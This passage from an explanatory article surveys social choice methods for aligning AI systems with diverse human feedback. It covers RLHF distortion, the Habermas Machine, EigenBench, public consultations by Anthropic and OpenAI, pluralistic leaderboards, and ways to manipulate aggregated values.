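With such a limit, RLHF can do far worse. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the original model almost never produces. Of the users, 97.5 per cent value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, and the other 2.5 per cent value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. At β = 5, b beats c in 3.1 per cent of comparisons and a beats c in 3.0 per cent, so b gets a slightly higher reward than a. Training cannot make c common enough to matter, so it favours b over a, although a's average utility is almost eight times as high. Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee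 because it compares a and b directly.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that judges compared and those that the model can produce. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, concludes that RLHF can come close to the highest achievable average utility when the two match. Otherwise, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who use RLHF therefore have good reason to collect comparisons of responses from their own model.

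All these results add up the utilities of different users, so they assume that one user's 0.2 means as much as another's. The totals also don't reflect how evenly a response's benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. With one comparison per judge, a developer cannot tell a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per judge can be enough if the judges' preferences have a sufficiently simple structure.

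## Collective decisions about the values of AI systems

Methods for training a chatbot on conflicting rankings take the annotators and the responses as given. But someone first has to decide who the judges are, what they rank, who writes the options and whether everyone must accept the same result. These decisions can affect a chatbot's behaviour more than the choice between voting rules such as Schulze's and Borda's.

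### Who judges, and what they rank

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to make these decisions deliberately. They expect this to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect feedback on factual questions to be more accurate, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

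Developers have often recruited annotators through online job platforms such as Mechanical Turk, whose workers may not represent the people an AI system affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes.

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses according to a written list of principles, and one can treat these principles as the judges. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call combining values moral aggregation and distinguish it from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. A system that does both must do one of them first. In one proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, people rank responses and explain how well each one satisfies the principles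 on a fixed list. The AI system learns to rate responses on each principle separately and then combines the ratings. This is the criteria-first order, so the rankings by principle may form a cycle in the last step even if the people's rankings do not.

People can rank whole models, general principles or responses to a prompt. Responses are concrete, but the developer has to guess how the judges' preferences extend to other prompts. Principles cover more cases, but people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Ranking whole models helps a developer choose one but gives little guidance on how to improve a model.

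The simplest proposal from Conitzer and colleagues changes only one step of ordinary training. Several people rank the same responses, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. The developer then chooses the rule openly, but needs several times as many rankings for each prompt. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how different people would rate a response, then simulate a vote by a representative population each time a user sends a prompt.

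### Baum's objection

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid ethical choices by telling an AI system to follow the values of society, because society has no single set of values. The result depends on three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A vote cannot settle who may take part in it. In the United States, for example, men made the decisions that first gave women the vote.

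Baum uses self-driving cars to show why the first two decisions matter. A car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers ignores everyone else affected by the pollution. Even with a single passenger, the result depends on how the car measures her values. An environmentalist who drives fast would teach the car a higher speed if it recorded her driving than if it asked her how people should drive. Condorcet's cycle is his main example of the difficulty with aggregation.

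Baum concludes that decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation may matter more than whether to use social choice. But he acknowledges that designers who write an AI system's values themselves also have to decide whose interests count. His objection therefore defeats the claim that a vote makes designers neutral, but it does not show that they should stop consulting people. Conitzer and colleagues raise many of the same questions.

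Baum also points out that an appeal to the wisdom of crowds needs an independent standard for judging which result is better. Factual questions have such a standard, so the argument from accuracy works best for them. For questions of value, a developer can at least repeat the count with different samples, questions and rules. If the result changes, the developer should publish that too and defend the version it chose.

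### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine uses Schulze's rule to help small groups find common ground. Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. A typical group of five discussed one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in about fifteen minutes:

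1. Each participant writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and Schulze's rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The participants rank several statements themselves, and Schulze's rule picks the winner.
5. They criticise the winner, the machine drafts revisions, and they rank those.
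6. They choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A 2022 system combined predicted ratings instead of rankings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that this required the doubtful assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. Combining rankings does not require this assumption.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were untrained participants, so the experiment does not show that the machine is better than a professional. Groups were less divided after the discussion. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

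The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), the assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies usually include.

Cycles were probably uncommon. The reward model scores the drafts for each participant, so a participant's predicted ranking cannot contain a cycle, and any cycle must come from disagreement between participants. Published accounts of the machine contain little about how often this happened, but Nasipuri and colleagues' work on its data implies an upper limit. The scores from their best method contradicted 1.39 per cent of the groups' majority preferences. Each group had ranked four statements, which form six pairs, so there was at most one contradiction for every twelve groups. Scores must contradict at least one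 majority preference in every cycle, so at most about 8 per cent of the groups can have had a cycle. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in at least 14 per cent of groups.

If a group of five has a cycle among its top three statements, Schulze's rule leaves at least two of them tied, so the tiebreaker determines what the group appears to have agreed on.

A more common problem may be that the machine predicts some people's rankings less accurately than others'. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that this could happen to people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Their predicted votes would then count for the wrong statements. The paper suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them. In the experiment, participants also ranked the final statements themselves, which limited the effect of wrong predictions.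 *Habermolt* (2026) delegates more to AI by having an agent interview each person, remember the answers and take part in later discussions on that person's behalf.

In larger groups, the order in which judgments are combined can matter again. One suggested method is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and then combine the tables in clusters of ten. The residents could inspect every stage. But a proposal can win at a majority of the tables even if most residents oppose it, as with the constitutional amendment that passes by three states to two.

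Some critics object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable statement may undermine the kind of discussion he defended. A statement that everyone can accept may also leave out the point on which they disagree. This omission may be reasonable for a group that needs a joint text, but a developer who wants to know what people value also needs a record of the disagreement.

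### Models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models' behaviour fits a written list of values, using the models as both judges and options. One list, for "universal kindness", includes an instruction to prefer the response that considers the effects on everyone involved. The models answer questions posted on Reddit, then compare one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its preference changes with the order, the result counts as a tie.

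The method gives equal weight to all scenarios and all criteria, but not to all judges. A model's weight as a judge is its own score, on the assumption that a model that behaves more kindly is also a better judge of kindness. From the comparisons, EigenBench calculates the share of trust Tᵢⱼ that judge i gives to model j, with each judge's shares adding up to 1. The scores t then satisfy

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ × Tᵢⱼ

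This looks circular, because the scores depend on the weights and the weights are the scores. A computer can find them by starting with equal weights, calculating the scores, using these as the new weights, and repeating until nothing changes. Suppose three models judge one another as follows:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Judge B** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
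| **Judge C** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Equal weights** | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| **EigenBench weights** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

C wins if all judges count equally, but A wins under EigenBench because C's strongest supporter, B, has a low score and therefore little influence.

This is a judges-first procedure, since it combines the criteria within each judge and then averages the judges. The scores cannot form a cycle. However, the result depends on which models take part. If two more copies of B join, each judge divides its trust among five models, and C overtakes A by 0.41 to 0.34. A group of models that share a bias could also raise one another's scores and so gain influence. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them.

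In one experiment, Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five sets of instructions, such as to act as a utilitarian or a Taoist. The instructions explained 79 per cent of the variation in the kindness scores, and differences between the models explained 21 per cent. Chang and colleagues interpret the 21 per cent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist when the instructions change. But a ranking of models by their values could be very different under other instructions.

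### Public consultations by AI developers

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into groups with similar votes. To rank the proposals, they multiplied together the shares of supporters in each group. With two groups, a proposal with 60 per cent support in both scores 0.36. One with 90 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other scores 0.27, although its average support is the same.

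Multiplying the shares gives each proposal one number, so there can be no cycle. It also favours proposals that appeal to both groups over those that divide them. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting list, which left out the most divisive proposals. Conitzer and colleagues consider this approach more principled than having researchers write the list themselves. But omitting a disputed principle does not settle how the chatbot should respond when a user raises the subject.

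OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which people judged responses instead of principles. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four responses to each prompt. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The participants' true agreement with the Spec may be lower, because the model's earlier training on human preferences could have influenced its rankings.

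OpenAI then had researchers read the responses and propose changes to the Spec. It also had a language model propose changes and keep those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The second method resembles Kemeny's rule, except that it considers only rankings that some wording of the Spec would produce.

The exercise was a public consultation in which OpenAI's internal reviewers, rather than either method, decided the outcome. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, taking into account safety, feasibility and other plans. The participants never voted on the proposals themselves. OpenAI focused on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

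Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the same participants' answers in *CoVal* to find out why people preferred some responses to others. The participants had rated criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, some wanted a balanced summary and others a clear position. One version of the dataset keeps such conflicting criteria, while the other keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this second version often reflects the dominant views.

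To test the criteria, they compared the resulting scores with a new set of human rankings. They combined these rankings by averaging each response's position, which is Borda's rule. The scores matched a little over 60 per cent of individual preferences and about 75 per cent of the combined order.

OpenAI has released the original rankings, which could help to answer the open question of how often majorities form cycles in human feedback. On average, about 17 people judged each of 986 prompts, so researchers could count the cycles among the responses to each prompt. Seventeen judges are too few to establish any particular cycle, but the rate across hundreds of prompts would still be informative.

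OpenAI also funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely discussed. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry.

### Several outcomes instead of one

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that when people disagree, AI developers could sometimes offer several options instead of choosing one for everyone. A chatbot could answer a controversial question by listing three typical views, using a voting rule to choose views that represent as many people as possible. Developers could also build different systems for different countries, or collect everyone's feedback first and then group people with similar preferences.

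Leaderboards can also take disagreement among users into account. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and 40 per cent rank them in the reverse order. An ordinary leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, although these are the three models that the 40 per cent like least. In the paper's second example, users hold ten different rankings, and each user's favourite is a, b or c.

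Both examples have the same majorities with the same margins. Schulze's rule, Borda's rule, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries use only the margins, so each gives the same result for both populations. To protect large minorities, the designers of a leaderboard need to know which preferences belong to the same user, so they must collect several comparisons from each user.

Haghtalab and colleagues call the top k models locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer some excluded model to all of them. In the first example, 40 per cent of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the top three are not locally stable. Replacing one of them with f would make the top three stable.

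Cycles can make such stability impossible. Suppose half of the users like models A, B, C and D and dislike W, X, Y and Z, while the other half feel the opposite. Within the first half, equal numbers rank their favourites ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and the second half has the same cycle among W, X, Y and Z. Any top three contains at most one model from one of the two sets. If that model is A, three quarters of the first half prefer D to everything in the top three. These users make up 37.5 per cent of all users, which is more than a third. Choosing B, C or D leads to the same problem.

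Haghtalab and colleagues therefore settle for approximate stability. Their method adds models in rounds, focusing on users whom the earlier choices represent badly. For a single list of k models, it guarantees that at most about 16/k of users prefer some excluded model to every model on the list. The guarantee is about four times weaker for a ranking that must work at every length. Neither guarantee constrains a top-ten list, because 16/10 is more than 100 per cent.

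The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues used votes from LMArena to construct users with different preferences for 20 kinds of prompt. The ordinary leaderboard failed the exact test for some short lists when users within each group had similar preferences, while the new rankings always passed. But real users may not form such clear groups. Exact stability also guarantees only that no sufficiently large group prefers the same excluded model to every model on the list, not that each group gets a proportional share of the places.

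### Behaviour that must be common to all

Some disagreements about a chatbot's behaviour require a single decision because that behaviour also affects people who do not use it. One group may want a model that helps with political manipulation, but the people targeted would suffer even if they had chosen a more cautious model themselves. OpenAI raises a related problem with its own survey, in which participants ranked responses to individual prompts without necessarily considering what would happen if a model gave the same help to millions of people.

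Conitzer and colleagues mention other reasons for a single shared AI system. A national government may need one that serves all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals could come into conflict. Offering every group its own model may also divide people more than their disagreements require.

Users can reasonably be left to choose things such as a chatbot's tone or how directly it gives its opinion, with common rules for behaviour that can seriously harm others. OpenAI similarly allows personalisation within fixed boundaries. But people may also disagree about where the boundaries should be, and a majority cycle can arise there too. Splitting users into groups cannot remove such a cycle, since the boundaries must be the same for everyone.

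### Manipulating the judges, the options and the rankings

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum took people's values as given. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how people could manipulate the result. Designers could admit only their allies as judges, ask loaded questions or divide the judges into favourable districts. Outsiders could hack the system, spread disinformation or keep opponents from taking part. In the most extreme case, a government might kill people with other values so that a powerful AI system would adopt the government's values. Past violence also affects the result, since Indigenous peoples would have more influence on any worldwide vote today if colonisers had not killed so many of them.

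The easiest way to manipulate an online vote is probably to vote many times. Conitzer and colleagues recommend considering rules under which nobody benefits from extra accounts. Selecting participants at random and checking their identities also makes manipulation harder, because an organised group cannot simply volunteer. AI systems would pose a greater problem if they ever gained a vote, since anyone with enough hardware could copy them. But Baum notes that excluding them only because they would outnumber people could be unjust if they deserved a vote.

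Whoever writes the options can influence the result without changing any votes. Conitzer and colleagues therefore stress independence of clones, a property the Habermas Machine has because it uses Schulze's rule. However, adding an option that everyone likes less than an existing one can still change the winner under that rule, and no rule can choose a statement that nobody has drafted. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates but did not require the drafts to cover a range of views. A simple improvement would be to let participants add their own statements.

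Judges can also misreport their preferences, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no reasonable rule for choosing a single winner can entirely prevent this. Conitzer and colleagues note that using the median removes the incentive to misreport when annotators rate a single response and each wants only to bring the result close to their own rating. Suppose one annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it a 6. A false rating of 0 would lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median would stay at 6. As with majority judgment, this protection does not apply when the ratings are used to choose between responses.

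The developer may be the hardest participant to guard against, because it can choose whichever defensible procedure is likely to give the result it wants. Baum compares such a process with the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate. A developer can reduce the suspicion that it has done this by announcing the judges, the options and the rule before collecting any rankings, and by letting outsiders repeat the count. It should also explain every decision that departs from the result.

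Teaching and open debate are acceptable ways to change people's values. Baum therefore argues that designers need a standard for telling acceptable influence from manipulation, and that they cannot get that standard from the vote they are trying to protect. He suggests combining social choice with other ethical principles, for example by letting people decide anything that would not greatly reduce overall welfare. This would limit the harm from a manipulated vote, but designers would have to decide what counts as welfare and how large a reduction is too large.
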